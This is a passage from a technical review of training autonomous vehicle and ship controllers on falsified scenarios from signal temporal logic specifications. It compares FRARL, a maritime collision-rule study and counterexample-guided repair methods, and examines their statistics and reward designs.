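A car can avoid collisions by hanging back, and the braking assistant's reward doesn't discourage this. A policy that crawls along the lane for 20 seconds gets the highest possible reward. FRARL's braking assistant also kept the safe distance more often, although neither its reward nor its specification mentions that distance. It may have learned to anticipate braking, or it may have driven more slowly. Wang and colleagues don't report speeds or distances travelled.

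The cruise controller trained with FRARL is unlikely to have driven very slowly. Driving at half the other car's speed for most of an episode would have lowered its reward by about 1.6 points, yet its episode reward was slightly higher than that of the other methods. A modest increase in caution could have left the reward almost unchanged, because the lower penalty for tailgating would have offset the loss.

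Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and progress in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They used STL to describe dangerous highway situations, such as another car cutting in, and generated matching scenarios, each with an example of a good response. They then trained an existing planner to imitate these responses, so the method is neither reinforcement learning nor a search against the current policy. They compared the results with those of a generator that uses a hand-weighted objective instead of an STL formula.

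In these tests, a failure is a collision that is the planner's fault or a departure from the road. Progress is the distance the planner travels in the undisturbed versions of the same scenes, relative to the distance the recorded driver travelled. The table shows the change in progress compared with a planner trained with no added scenarios.

| Added training data | Failures in critical scenarios | Change in progress |
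|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| The same scenes without the attack | 40.5% | +0.013 |
| STL scenarios | 34.0% | −0.011 |
| STL scenarios, response keeps 1.5 s behind | 26.7% | −0.037 |
| Hand-weighted scenarios, response keeps 1.5 s behind | 21.7% | −0.045 |

The STL scenarios alone reduced failures by 2.8 percentage points. Adding a clause requiring the example response to stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the other car reduced them by another 7.3 points. The planner also made less progress, as planners with fewer failures generally did. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the following distance in the examples mattered more than the method that generated the attacks. The hand-weighted generator produced the safest of the five planners, which was also the slowest.

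*OnCue* (2026), a study of scenarios in which something blocks the driver's view, tested the effect of speed. Training on critical scenarios reduced collisions, but a control planner that only drove more slowly achieved 57 per cent of the same reduction. The remaining 43 per cent suggests that the training taught more than caution, and the benefit carried over to a second planner and to scenarios from other generators. One could easily add the same control to the FRARL experiment by slowing the PPO braking assistant until it covers the same distance as FRARL's, then counting how many of its 1,287 collisions remain.

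## Does the method work for rules that unfold over time, such as those of the sea?

In the driving experiment, a single moment was enough to show a violation, but at sea it usually isn't. When two ships approach each other, at least one has to change course in good time, and nobody can tell from a snapshot whether it did. Müller and colleagues studied such rules in a paper first released in October 2025 and published in final form in *Ocean Engineering* in 2026. Their policies followed the rules more often in situations where the rules applied, but reached their destinations much less often.

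### Who gives way

The collision regulations belong to a 1972 treaty that took effect on 15 July 1977, according to NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the official American edition. They distinguish three kinds of encounter between two ships with engines. An overtaking vessel must keep out of the way of the one it overtakes, according to the UN shipping agency's summary, IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. Two vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's port side. When their paths cross, the vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way. It should also avoid crossing ahead of the other vessel if circumstances allow, according to the text reprinted in Portreath Harbour's *Section II*.

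The legal text leaves a lot to judgement. Two vessels are in a head-on situation when one sees the other "ahead or nearly ahead", but a computer program needs an exact angle. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote the regulations as metric temporal logic, with angles and time limits in place of such phrases. Müller and colleagues adopted the three rules under which our vessel must give way and added robustness values. They left out two other rules, the stand-on vessel's duty to hold its course and the last-minute manoeuvre for when the other vessel fails to act as required.

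### The rule, read aloud

All three rules share one formula. With the study's settings and times in seconds, it is

$$G\Big(\text{persistent encounter} \rightarrow \big(F_{[60,135]}\,\text{turn} \;\land\; F_{[60,210]}\,\neg\,\text{collision course}\big)\Big)$$

The rule applies at every moment of the voyage. If an encounter begins and lasts at least 60 seconds, our vessel must have turned by 20 degrees at some moment between 60 and 135 seconds after the encounter began, and the two vessels must no longer be on a collision course at some moment between 60 and 210 seconds after it began.

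The 60 seconds represent the time a human operator would need to decide whether the encounter will persist. In a crossing or head-on encounter the turn must be to starboard, while an overtaking vessel may turn either way. "Eventually" requires our vessel to be off the collision course at only one moment, so it could turn away and then turn back. Turning back would begin a new encounter, and "always" means the rule would apply again.

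In an encounter, the other vessel must lie in a certain sector around ours, its heading must fall in a certain range relative to ours, and the two must be on a collision course. The sector check draws two lines through our position and tests which side of each line the other vessel is on. The heading check works the same way with directions. For overtaking, another predicate checks that our vessel is faster.

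The collision check draws a protected circle with a radius of 900 metres around each vessel. It tests whether the circles would touch if both vessels held their course and speed, and whether the vessels are closing fast enough to meet within 420 seconds. The dangerous relative velocities form a cone around the direction from our vessel to the other, and roboticists call this cone a *velocity obstacle*. The turn predicate compares our current heading with our heading when the encounter became persistent, so it depends on the past.

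Each predicate's margin is in seconds. A vessel that doesn't turn is 20 degrees short of the required turn. Making up that shortfall takes 23 seconds at the highest turning rate in the simulation, so the turn predicate scores about −23. The distribution of the baseline's scores has a peak at around −20, which Müller and colleagues identify as runs where the vessel heads for its goal without attempting a manoeuvre.

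### Why a 20-degree turn may not be enough

Suppose our vessel sails north at 10 m/s and another approaches from starboard, sailing west at 10 m/s towards the same point. The distance between them shrinks by 14.1 metres a second, so the collision check first becomes true when they are $420\cdot 14.1$, or about 5,940, metres apart. The encounter counts as persistent sixty seconds later, when the vessels are about 5,090 metres apart.

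To keep things simple, let our vessel turn to starboard instantly, by an angle $\theta$. At equal speeds, this rotates the relative motion by half that angle, so the vessels pass each other at a distance of

$$5{,}090\,\sin(\theta/2)\ \text{metres}$$

A turn of 20 degrees gives a distance of about 880 metres. The circles touch at 1,800 metres, so this turn satisfies the first half of the requirement but not the second. To satisfy the second, our vessel would have to turn by about 41 degrees.

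A search that minimised only the distance between the vessels would miss many violations of this rule, because our vessel breaks it by turning to port or by turning a minute too late, even if the vessels pass three kilometres apart. The driving specification had no violations of this kind.

As before, the search minimises input robustness until an encounter occurs and then minimises output robustness, which here is the margin by which our vessel turned and ended the danger.

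### The comparison

Müller and colleagues trained all their policies with PPO for 20 million steps, using ten random seeds for each method. Each policy is a recurrent network, which carries memory from one time step to the next. The first version of the study used a network without memory, whose observations included the current heading but not the heading at the start of the encounter. Retaining that earlier heading should make it easier for a policy to determine whether the vessel has turned far enough.

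The reward also can't be given until the rule can be evaluated. In the first version, the simulator evaluated each encounter only after the full 210 seconds, or 14 steps of 15 seconds. PPO then had to assign credit or blame to the earlier rudder commands. Waiting until the end of the voyage would have made this even harder.

The baseline policies trained on a new random scenario in every episode. The other vessel's accelerations varied at random but tended to return to an average, which produced more natural courses than independent noise would. Müller and colleagues tuned the baseline over 90 runs, so it is a more demanding comparison than the untuned PPO policies in the driving study. The other policies trained on scenarios found by CMA-ES, particle swarm optimization or simulated annealing.

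There were two test sets of 10,000 scenarios each. The ordinary set came from the same distribution as the baseline's training scenarios. The falsified set came from the searches during training, so its scenarios resemble those used to train the falsification-trained policies. The table gives averages over the ten seeds, and "engagement" is the share of scenarios with a persistent encounter.

| | Baseline | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
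|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary scenarios** | | | | |
| Goal reached | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| Engagement | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Compliance when the rule applies | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Compliance over all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| **Falsified scenarios** | | | | |
| Goal reached | 30.6% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| Engagement | 66.1% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
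| Compliance when the rule applies | 35.9% | 73.3% | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Compliance over all scenarios | 57.6% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

### Twelve points or half a point?

In ordinary scenarios where the rule applied, compliance rose by 11 to 12 percentage points. Over all ordinary scenarios it rose by less than one. Both figures are correct, because a scenario without an encounter counts as compliant (vacuous satisfaction again). If $e$ is engagement and $c$ is compliance when the rule applies, then compliance over all scenarios is

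$$(1-e) + e\,c$$

This gives $0.790 + 0.210\cdot 0.783 = 0.954$ for the baseline and $0.624 + 0.376\cdot 0.900 = 0.962$ for CMA-ES. These values differ slightly from the table because the product of averages over seeds is not exactly the average of the products.

Per 10,000 scenarios, the baseline had about 2,100 encounters and mishandled about 460, while the CMA-ES policies had about 3,760 and mishandled about 380. The CMA-ES policies failed less than half as often per encounter but had nearly twice as many encounters. If they had had only as many encounters as the baseline, with the same failure rate per encounter, their overall compliance would have been 97.9 per cent.

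It isn't obvious which figure matters more. Both groups faced the same 10,000 scenarios, so the difference in how often they had encounters comes from the policies. Müller and colleagues prefer the figure for scenarios with an encounter, because giving way can be tested only when a vessel has to do it. But that figure compares the policies on different encounters. The baseline may avoid the easy encounters, by chance or by turning early, and get into only the hard ones, in which case its 78.3 per cent would come from a harder set than the CMA-ES policies' 90.0 per cent.

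On the falsified set, the improvement is large and doesn't depend on how one counts. The falsification-trained policies had fewer encounters than the baseline and handled them better, so compliance over all scenarios rose from 57.6 to about 87 per cent. However, this test favoured the new method. For ordinary traffic, comparing only scenarios in which both policies had an encounter would help resolve the ambiguity.

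### How sure are the differences?

Müller and colleagues ran two sets of significance tests using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty. They treated each seed as one observation. In the set comparing training scenarios, those from the searches had much lower input robustness than random ones, with $t$ between 44.5 and 51.9. This confirms that the searches work, but it was expected, since input robustness is one of the two things the searches minimise.

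The other set compared output robustness in the ordinary test scenarios where the rule applied. The average margin was 10.9 seconds for the baseline and 15.2 to 16.8 seconds for the others, with $t$ between 3.6 and 4.1. All these results have a $p$-value below 0.001.

An average margin can be misleading, though. The CMA-ES policies had a larger average margin on the falsified scenarios (19.2 seconds) than on the ordinary ones (15.4 seconds), yet they broke the rule in 27 per cent of the falsified encounters, compared with 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. Wide turns in some encounters must have outweighed the failures in others. Comparing compliance rates directly is a better test. Welch's test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a $t$ of about 5 for compliance when the rule applies. It gives only 1.2 to 1.9 for compliance over all ordinary scenarios, so that improvement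 could easily be due to chance, at least for CMA-ES.

The three search algorithms perform about equally well. Their compliance rates differ by at most 0.8 points on ordinary scenarios and 1.6 on falsified ones, while the standard deviation between seeds is 1.4 to 3.9 points. An engineer can probably pick whichever is easiest to run. The similar results could also mean that the details of the search matter less than giving the controller encounters to train on. The study has no baseline trained only on random scenarios containing an encounter, with no search against the current policy. Such a baseline would show how much of the gain comes from the encounters themselves.

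The amount of computation wasn't equal either, since the 20 million training steps don't include the simulations run by the searches. Müller and colleagues argue that falsification needs less computation than random sampling when the aim is very high compliance, because the computation per adversarial scenario stays roughly constant while random scenarios contain fewer and fewer failures. They don't report a baseline trained for longer with the same total computation.

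### What the first version adds

The 2025 version used five seeds, and its baseline trained on a fixed set of 10,000 random scenarios. It reported each type of encounter separately:

| Encounter | Baseline: encounters | Baseline: compliance | CMA-ES: encounters | CMA-ES: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1,287 | 93% | 1,675 | 96% |
| Head-on | 689 | 96% | 860 | 98% |
| Overtaking | 1,266 | 78% | 1,741 | 94% |

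Most of the improvement came from overtaking, where the baseline's standard deviation was 29.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the falsification-trained policies. Four baseline policies at 93 per cent and one at 20 per cent would produce that average and spread. So the first version may mostly have shown that falsification prevents an occasional failed training run.

The final version is more convincing because one bad run can't account for its gap of 11 or 12 points. It used ten seeds, a tuned baseline and a new random scenario for every episode, and the baseline's compliance when the rule applied had a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

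### Why do fewer vessels arrive?

On ordinary scenarios, the falsification-trained policies reached their goal about 30 percentage points less often than the baseline. Müller and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reaching the goal and obeying the rules, and they consider it necessary to put correct manoeuvres first. In crossing and overtaking encounters, the CMA-ES policy they plotted made larger evasive manoeuvres than the baseline.

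Giving way can't explain the whole loss. The CMA-ES policies missed the goal in 54.4 per cent of ordinary scenarios but had an encounter in 37.6 per cent. Even if they missed the goal in every scenario with an encounter, that leaves at least 16.8 per cent of scenarios in which they missed it although the rule never applied. That is more than a quarter of the scenarios without an encounter. For the baseline, the same calculation leaves at least 3.9 per cent. Some of these vessels may have missed the goal because they took a long way round to prevent an encounter, which would be due to caution rather than obeying the rule.

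The time limit is probably part of the reason. A scenario lasts 20 minutes, and our vessel starts 8 to 12 kilometres south of its goal. Its reward drops when it sails slower than 7.5 m/s or faster than 10 m/s. In the crossing example, turning 41 degrees and then heading back to the goal lengthens a 10-kilometre voyage to roughly 11 kilometres. At 8.5 m/s, the direct voyage takes just under 20 minutes and the longer one almost 22. A vessel that obeyed the rule perfectly could then count as a failure for arriving late. At 10 m/s it would still arrive in time, so a policy could learn to make up for the detour, but with little room for error.

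The reward weights also encourage caution. In the final version, reaching the goal earns 3 points and breaking the rule apparently loses 6. Progress earns 0.0003 points per metre, or another 3 points over 10 kilometres. One violation therefore cancels the reward for a successful voyage of that length, ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties. The first version also gave a bonus for each encounter handled correctly, so the vessel could earn more by getting into more encounters. The final version seems to have only the penalty.

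The same penalty has a different effect on each group of policies. The baseline breaks the rule in 4.3 per cent of ordinary scenarios, so it loses an average of about 0.26 points per voyage, assuming one violation in each scenario where it breaks the rule. It breaks the rule in 42.4 per cent of the falsified scenarios and loses an average of 2.5 points. A policy trained on falsified scenarios therefore has about ten times as much to gain from avoiding violations, and may give up more progress to do so. Lowering the penalty for these policies might restore some arrivals without losing much compliance, but nobody has tried several weights.

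Training only on scenarios from the pool could also have reduced arrivals because the goal is hard to reach in them. Even the baseline reached it in only 30.6 per cent of them, so a policy that trains there rarely collects the goal bonus and gets little practice at ordinary sailing. The results on the falsified set are consistent with this. The falsification-trained policies reached the goal there only 3 to 4 percentage points less often than the baseline, while breaking the rule less than a third as often. The gap should have been much wider if safe manoeuvring always reduced arrivals as much as it did in the ordinary scenarios. The policies seem to have learned a reasonable compromise for the traffic they trained on and then applied it to calmer traffic, where it is too cautious.

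There is also evidence from another study that a policy can follow the rules and still reach its goal. Krasowski and Althoff trained a policy that could choose only actions that a separate program had checked against the rules. In their tests on critical traffic situations, it always complied, never collided and reached its goal at a high rate. Their policies without this check often broke the rules and collided even after training, including those whose reward took the rules into account. The two studies used different scenarios and action sets, so their goal rates aren't directly comparable, but the regulations alone seem unlikely to explain a drop of about 30 points.

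Müller and colleagues could narrow down the cause by using data they already have to report arrivals separately for voyages with and without an encounter. New training runs with a longer time limit or a smaller penalty would test two of the other explanations. The results would still be limited to two motor vessels in open water, in a simulation where the other vessel obeys the rules. Müller and colleagues have not yet tried the policies on a real ship.

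## What have other ways of learning from counterexamples achieved?

FRARL and the maritime method replay a counterexample so that PPO can find a better response by trial and error. Other methods find a better response first and then train the controller to produce it. Most of these start with a controller that already performs well, so they also aim to preserve its existing abilities.

### Refining a policy that already works

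In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) start from a high-reward policy trained with PPO. They use Bayesian optimization to search for its failures, varying uncertain quantities such as the mass of a cart or the initial speed of a lunar lander. After finding a failure, they exclude the region around it from the search so that they don't keep finding the same one.

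In the *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Bayesian optimization with 200 simulations per search found an average of 174 failures for a pole balanced on a cart, 80 for a pendulum, 41 for a two-legged walker and 41 for a lander. Random sampling found 124, 2, 36 and 2 respectively. The random results give a rough estimate of how often each policy fails within the allowed ranges. The cart policy failed in more than half of the random simulations, so it hardly counts as a working controller under these conditions, while the pendulum and lander policies failed in about 1 per cent.

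A toy example shows how little may have to change. A policy on a small grid walks along one row, crosses a forbidden square and then moves to the next row, where the goal is. If it changes rows before the forbidden square, it joins a route that it already knows from another starting point, so a single different decision repairs the run. In general, the refinement has three steps:

1. In each failed run, find the first state where the policy's action breaks the rule, and go back to the states before it.
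2. Train a separate *sub-policy* from there, with a reward that combines the original reward and a penalty for violations.
3. Use the sub-policy's successful runs to update the original policy.

The update in step 3 resembles PPO, but it compares the policy's probability for an action with the sub-policy's probability, and it sets the advantage to 1. PPO's objective then reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sub}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

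Suppose the sub-policy changes rows with probability 0.8 and the original policy with probability 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the original policy's probability brings a gain until it reaches 0.96, whereas in ordinary PPO the gain would end at 0.12. Clipping therefore doesn't keep the original policy close to its previous version here.

The policy stays similar mainly because the updates are few and use only states from the failing runs. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta don't limit how much the policy changes, but measure the change afterwards by comparing the states that the old and new policies visit. The average distance between these states ranges from 1.3 for the cart to 11.2 for the walker. The distance combines positions, angles and speeds, so it is hard to tell whether 11.2 is large.

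The method can't handle temporal specifications, because its statistical models need a smooth function of the trajectory. It can also misjudge rules that join two conditions with "and". One example rule forbids a lander from being below 5 m and tilted past −0.5 at the same time. The search adds the two margins, (height − 5) + (angle + 0.5), and treats a negative sum as a violation. An upright lander at a height of 1 m would score −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, although it doesn't break the rule. Rescaling the variables, as Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta do, makes such false alarms rarer but can't rule them out. STL avoids them by taking the larger margin, so the safety rule "at least 5 m up or not tilted too far" has a robustness value of $\max(-4, 0.5)=0.5$, which is a pass.

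### When there is no safe way to the goal

Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use minima and maxima to combine margins and extend the method to several cooperating controllers. They also address failures that a policy can avoid only by giving up its goal. If the sub-policy's corrections don't repair a run, a second round of training drops the original reward near the violation and instead rewards the policy for staying just inside the limit. For example, two walkers carrying a package learn to stop and balance it.

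They tested the method on the walkers, on a platoon of three cars, and on a robot ant whose legs act as separate agents. Their searches found 437 counterexamples in total. After the first round 45 remained, and after the second round 10 remained. Those last 10 all started in states from which no policy could recover, so the search should have excluded them, like the case of the stationary car one metre ahead.

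Making a policy safer can lower its reward. Gangopadhyay and colleagues state as a proposition that if the original policy earned the highest possible reward, a corrected run can't earn more than the failed run did. This follows almost from the definition of "highest possible", but it is useful to remember when a repaired controller turns out to be slower.

### What the theory guarantees

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Data-Driven Policy Refinement* (Baheri, 2023) analyses a similar loop. Bayesian optimization finds the environment where the current policy has the lowest robustness value. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour, then uses the failure to update the policy. The paper contains five theorems and no experiments.

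According to the main theorem, the loop converges to a policy that satisfies the specification. The proof assumes that no refinement lowers the worst robustness value, which is hard to guarantee because repairing one failure can cause another. Even with this assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. The worst value could rise from −2 to −1.5 to −1.25 and continue towards −1, while the policy still violates the specification.

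A second theorem limits how much harm refinement can do. Let $C$ be the largest change that one refinement makes to the network's weights, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the robustness value $g$ can change with them. In a fixed environment $e$, after $n-1$ refinements,

$$g(\theta_n;e)\;\ge\;g(\theta_1;e)-L\,C\,(n-1)$$

If $LC=0.5$ m, a scenario that the original policy passed with 2 m to spare is sure to stay safe for three refinements. Baheri presents the bound as a way to judge how close the final policy is to complying, but the bound weakens with every refinement, so it seems more useful as a guarantee for scenarios that already work. $L$ is hard to find for a neural network in a simulator, and no finite $L$ exists if a tiny change in the weights can make the outcome jump.

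The other theorems also depend on strong assumptions. One bounds the difference between the policy's reward on its training samples and its reward in the real environment, assuming that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution. But a falsification search chooses each sample based on earlier ones. Another assumes that a small error in the model guarantees an equally small error in expected reward. If a simulated car stops one centimetre short of an obstacle and the real car touches it, however, that tiny model error changes the reward by the full crash penalty. The convergence-rate theorem has only a proof sketch, which assumes that the improvements shrink over time. Baheri recommends formally verifying the final policy in any case.

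### Searching for the right control signal

Many neural controllers learn from recorded pairs of states and correct commands instead of from rewards. Training such a controller on a counterexample therefore requires the command it should have given. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) finds that command by search.

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control brakes too late and comes too close to the car ahead. AutoRepair finds the part of the run that violates the STL requirement and searches for a replacement command signal that starts before the violation. The replacement might brake the car earlier and then return control to the network. A genetic algorithm searches for signals that raise the robustness value while changing the original commands as little as possible. It returns several trade-offs between these two aims, and AutoRepair picks one. The repaired run becomes training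 data for the network.

Lyu and colleagues tested two networks on each of three systems: a cruise control, a fuel controller and a water tank. They simulated 10,000 random runs per network, repaired the unsafe ones and retrained the network. The table gives the share of 1,000 new runs that met the requirement, for three ways of picking the compromise.

| Controller | Original | Just safe enough | Closest to the original commands | Random safe choice |
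|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Retraining made the controller less safe in six of the 18 cases, once by more than 21 percentage points. None of the three ways of choosing worked for every controller. Using the random choice throughout would have raised safety by 2.6 points on average, while using the "just safe enough" choice would have lowered it by 0.4. An engineer can do better by trying all three and keeping the network with the best results on the original 10,000 runs. This would have picked the best option in every row, for an average gain of 7.1 points.

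The second cruise controller's safety rate rose by 12.6 points with the "just safe enough" choice, while the distance it travelled hardly changed. This is some evidence that a controller can become safer without becoming much slower.

AutoRepair is slow, taking between 3 and 11 minutes per repair. Repairing the second cruise controller's 1,800 unsafe runs one at a time would take nearly 12 days, although the repairs can run in parallel. The failures also came from random runs, so the results show how well AutoRepair corrects fairly common mistakes. It could take its failures from a falsification search instead, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test that. They compared the repaired controllers only with the originals, so we don't know how much the repaired signals contribute beyond ordinary retraining.

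### Following the gradient

With a differentiable model of the system, a training algorithm can calculate how to improve the controller's response. In the earlier braking example, if the car ahead brakes at $b$ and ours at $a$, the final gap is $450/b-450/a$. At $b=6.1$ and $a=6$ m/s², the gap is −1.2 m. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $450/a^2=12.5$, so braking 0.1 m/s² harder adds about 1.2 m and just prevents the crash. PPO would have to learn this from random variations in the braking command.

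In *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Leung and Pavone (2022) train a controller by alternating between maximising robustness and searching for failures. The controller is a recurrent network, like the maritime policies. They describe an earlier method that alternated in the same way, but its controller received only the current state and so could handle fewer kinds of rules.

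Their main test uses a simulated car-like robot. It must drive slowly inside one region for a set time, then go to a goal and stay there, without ever touching an obstacle. In each round, the researchers sample starting positions and layouts at random and keep those in which the controller violates any of these requirements. They then continue training on these failures together with a fresh random sample. The controller therefore keeps practising ordinary situations, unlike in the maritime method or in FRARL after its warm-up.

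When trained with the gradient alone, without human examples, the controller always passed the obstacle on the right and missed the required region whenever that region was on the left. Leung and Pavone recorded 32 demonstrations with a game controller and added a penalty for deviating from them, after which the robot used both sides. Local improvements can't easily move a route to the other side of an obstacle, because the routes in between run through the obstacle.

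After five rounds, the controller satisfied the rule in 91 of 100 random trials. Leung and Pavone then let it correct itself while driving. At each time step it predicted the rest of the run, and if the expected robustness value was negative, it adjusted some of its weights before acting. With this addition it succeeded in all 100 trials, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The correction also requires a model of the system on board the robot.

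### Protecting what already works

None of these methods guarantees that a repair leaves good behaviour intact. Lu, Cleaveland and Sokolsky (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, include this requirement in the repair problem. They divide the initial states into those where the controller succeeds and those where it fails, then use simulated annealing to adjust the controller's parameters to repair as many of the failing states as possible. A *barrier* in the objective penalises changes that endanger the successful states. The repaired controllers had higher average STL robustness than those from the comparison methods, though, as with the ships, a high average can hide individual violations.

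*Reachability analysis* computes where a controller could lead the system from a set of starting states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses it to find corrections to the controller's actions and compiles them into a small patch. The idea comes from circuit design, where engineers often patch a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

Counterexamples can also make learning itself safer. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes a learner that builds a simplified map of the safe and unsafe regions it has explored. When a statistical test indicates too much risk, the learner stops exploring and trains offline on parts of the map that lead to unsafe states. It then returns to the environment, ideally without repeating those mistakes.

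### How do they compare with training on falsified scenarios?

| Method | Source of the correction | Main requirements | Protection of existing behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta | A sub-policy | Simulator, original reward | Few updates, only on failing runs |
| Lyu and colleagues | Search over command signals | Simulator, much computation | Small changes to the commands |
| Leung and Pavone | Gradient of the robustness value | Differentiable model, demonstrations | New random scenarios in every round |
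| Lu and colleagues | Search over controller parameters | Initial states known to work | Barrier in the objective |
| *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* | Reachability verifier | A system the verifier can analyse | Small patch |

FRARL and the maritime method need only a simulator and a reward that reflects the rule, but they do nothing specific to preserve existing behaviour. None of the studies in the table compares its method with the repeated searching and training that FRARL and the maritime method use. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta come closest to doing so. They trained policies from scratch with a penalty for violations, using ordinary runs, counterexamples from one search, or both. The table shows how many failures a search then found.

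| Task | Ordinary runs | Counterexamples only | Both | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Walker | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lander | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The 89 for the refined pendulum policy contradicts the paper's text, which reports no remaining failures. It equals the number for ordinary runs, so it may be a copying error. Refinement also took fewer training steps than training on both kinds of runs (0.2 to 2.8 million versus 1 to 8 million), but the refinement figure excludes the steps that produced the original policy.

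Training only on counterexamples did worse than training on ordinary runs for the pendulum and the walker, because the new policy failed in situations that the original had handled. Adding ordinary runs to the counterexamples helped on all four tasks. These results support the suspicion that the maritime policies suffered from training only on scenarios from the pool. They don't test FRARL, though, because a policy trained on the results of a single search can't correct the new failures that this training causes.

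The multi-agent study also includes policies trained from scratch with counterexamples. They took the longest to train and corrected the fewest failures. Gangopadhyay and colleagues blame the poor result on the penalty, which lacked the weighting used for the refined policies. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of refinement from the effect of a better reward.

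## Does a specification really replace a hand-built reward for the adversary?

Wang and colleagues claim that with falsification they don't have to design a reward function for the adversary. This is true of their driving experiment, but their RARL adversary didn't need a hand-designed reward either, because it received the negative of the policy's reward. The experiment includes no adversary with a separate reward.

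The specification did change the adversary's aim in the cruise-control task, where the RARL adversary could also earn reward by making the car follow too slowly. However, Wang and colleagues could have fixed this without temporal logic by giving the cruise control's adversary the negative of the braking assistant's reward. This would have rewarded the same violations as the formula, though still without a signal for near misses.

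Wang and colleagues also argue that their adversary has fewer parameters to optimise. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 4,096 weights between those layers alone, far more than the number of parameters in a distribution over a few accelerations. Having fewer parameters makes the optimisation smaller, but it saves no design work because engineers don't choose network weights by hand.

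### Rules about the order of events

The claim that a specification replaces a hand-built reward is stronger for rules that depend on the order of events, such as the ban on overtaking on the right. A learned adversary normally needs a reward that depends only on the current state and action (the *Markov property*). A search scores the whole run after it ends, so it can take the order of events into account.

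Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) explain in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that using the robustness value as a reward can destabilise learning or even make it diverge, because the value depends on the history of the run. A common remedy is to add past observations to the state. The maritime rule takes 14 steps to evaluate, so a learner with the ship policy's eleven observations would need 15 sets of them, or 165 numbers. At the driving simulator's 25 steps a second, a rule spanning 20 seconds would need about 2,500 numbers.

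The search does much to avoid this, because it can minimise any function of a finished run, including a short program that checks whether one car was behind, then alongside, then in front. Müller and colleagues describe an earlier ship study that simply minimised a sum of distances towards a collision. Temporal logic adds a fixed procedure for turning a rule into a graded score, so an engineer who changes the rule doesn't have to invent a new score.

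People can also check a formula more easily than a set of reward weights. A ship's officer can say whether a 20-degree turn is large enough to be noticed, but would struggle to judge a coefficient of −0.05 for steering effort.

For the ships, having the adversary aim at violations instead of low reward would make a real difference. One violation apparently reduces the policy's reward by about as much as a successful voyage increases it, so an adversary given the negated reward could gain as much by keeping the vessel from its destination as by causing a violation.

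### The weights inside a robustness value

The robustness value is also an objective function, weighted by the scales of its predicates. The maritime study divides speed differences by 0.12 m/s², distances by 15 m/s and angles by 0.015 radians per second. A speed difference of 1 m/s scores 8.3 seconds, the same as 125 metres or about 7 degrees. If the simulated vessel could accelerate twice as hard, the same speed difference would count as only 62.5 metres. The search might then take a different direction, even though the regulations hadn't changed.

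These exchange rates come from the vessel's physical limits, so nobody has to tune them. That is an advantage over a reward whose coefficients come from a grid search, but the limits don't necessarily give the best scale for finding violations.

The constant $M$, which ranks scenarios without an encounter behind all others, needs less care. CMA-ES and particle swarm optimization only compare scores, so any sufficiently large $M$ has the same effect. Simulated annealing also uses the size of the difference, so with a very large $M$ it would almost never move from a scenario with an encounter to one without, even if it had to do so to reach a violation.

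Writing the formula requires further choices. The ship rule needs six kinds of predicate, a protected radius, several time limits, a minimum turn and angles for each type of encounter. Krasowski and Althoff set its parameters using knowledge of navigation. If any of these choices is bad, the search could still work but find many violations of a rule that nobody intended.

| Design work | What falsification does with it |
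|---|---|
| Rewarding each stage of an ordered violation | Removes it, because the search scores whole runs |
| Weighting the adversary's aims | Replaces it partly with scales for the predicates |
| Deciding what "too close" or "in time" means | Moves it into the formula |
| Keeping the contest fair | Moves it from limits on force to starting distances and rules for the adversary |
| Setting up the adversary's learning | Replaces it with search settings, such as the number of simulations |
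| Designing the policy's reward | Leaves it in place |

The policy's reward is the largest part left to design by hand. Wang and colleagues tuned theirs by grid search, and the maritime reward has seven terms. The ship formula helps with one of those terms by determining when the policy receives the penalty for breaking the rule, but the engineer still has to decide how large that penalty should be compared with the reward for arriving.

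### A learned adversary with a temporal-logic reward

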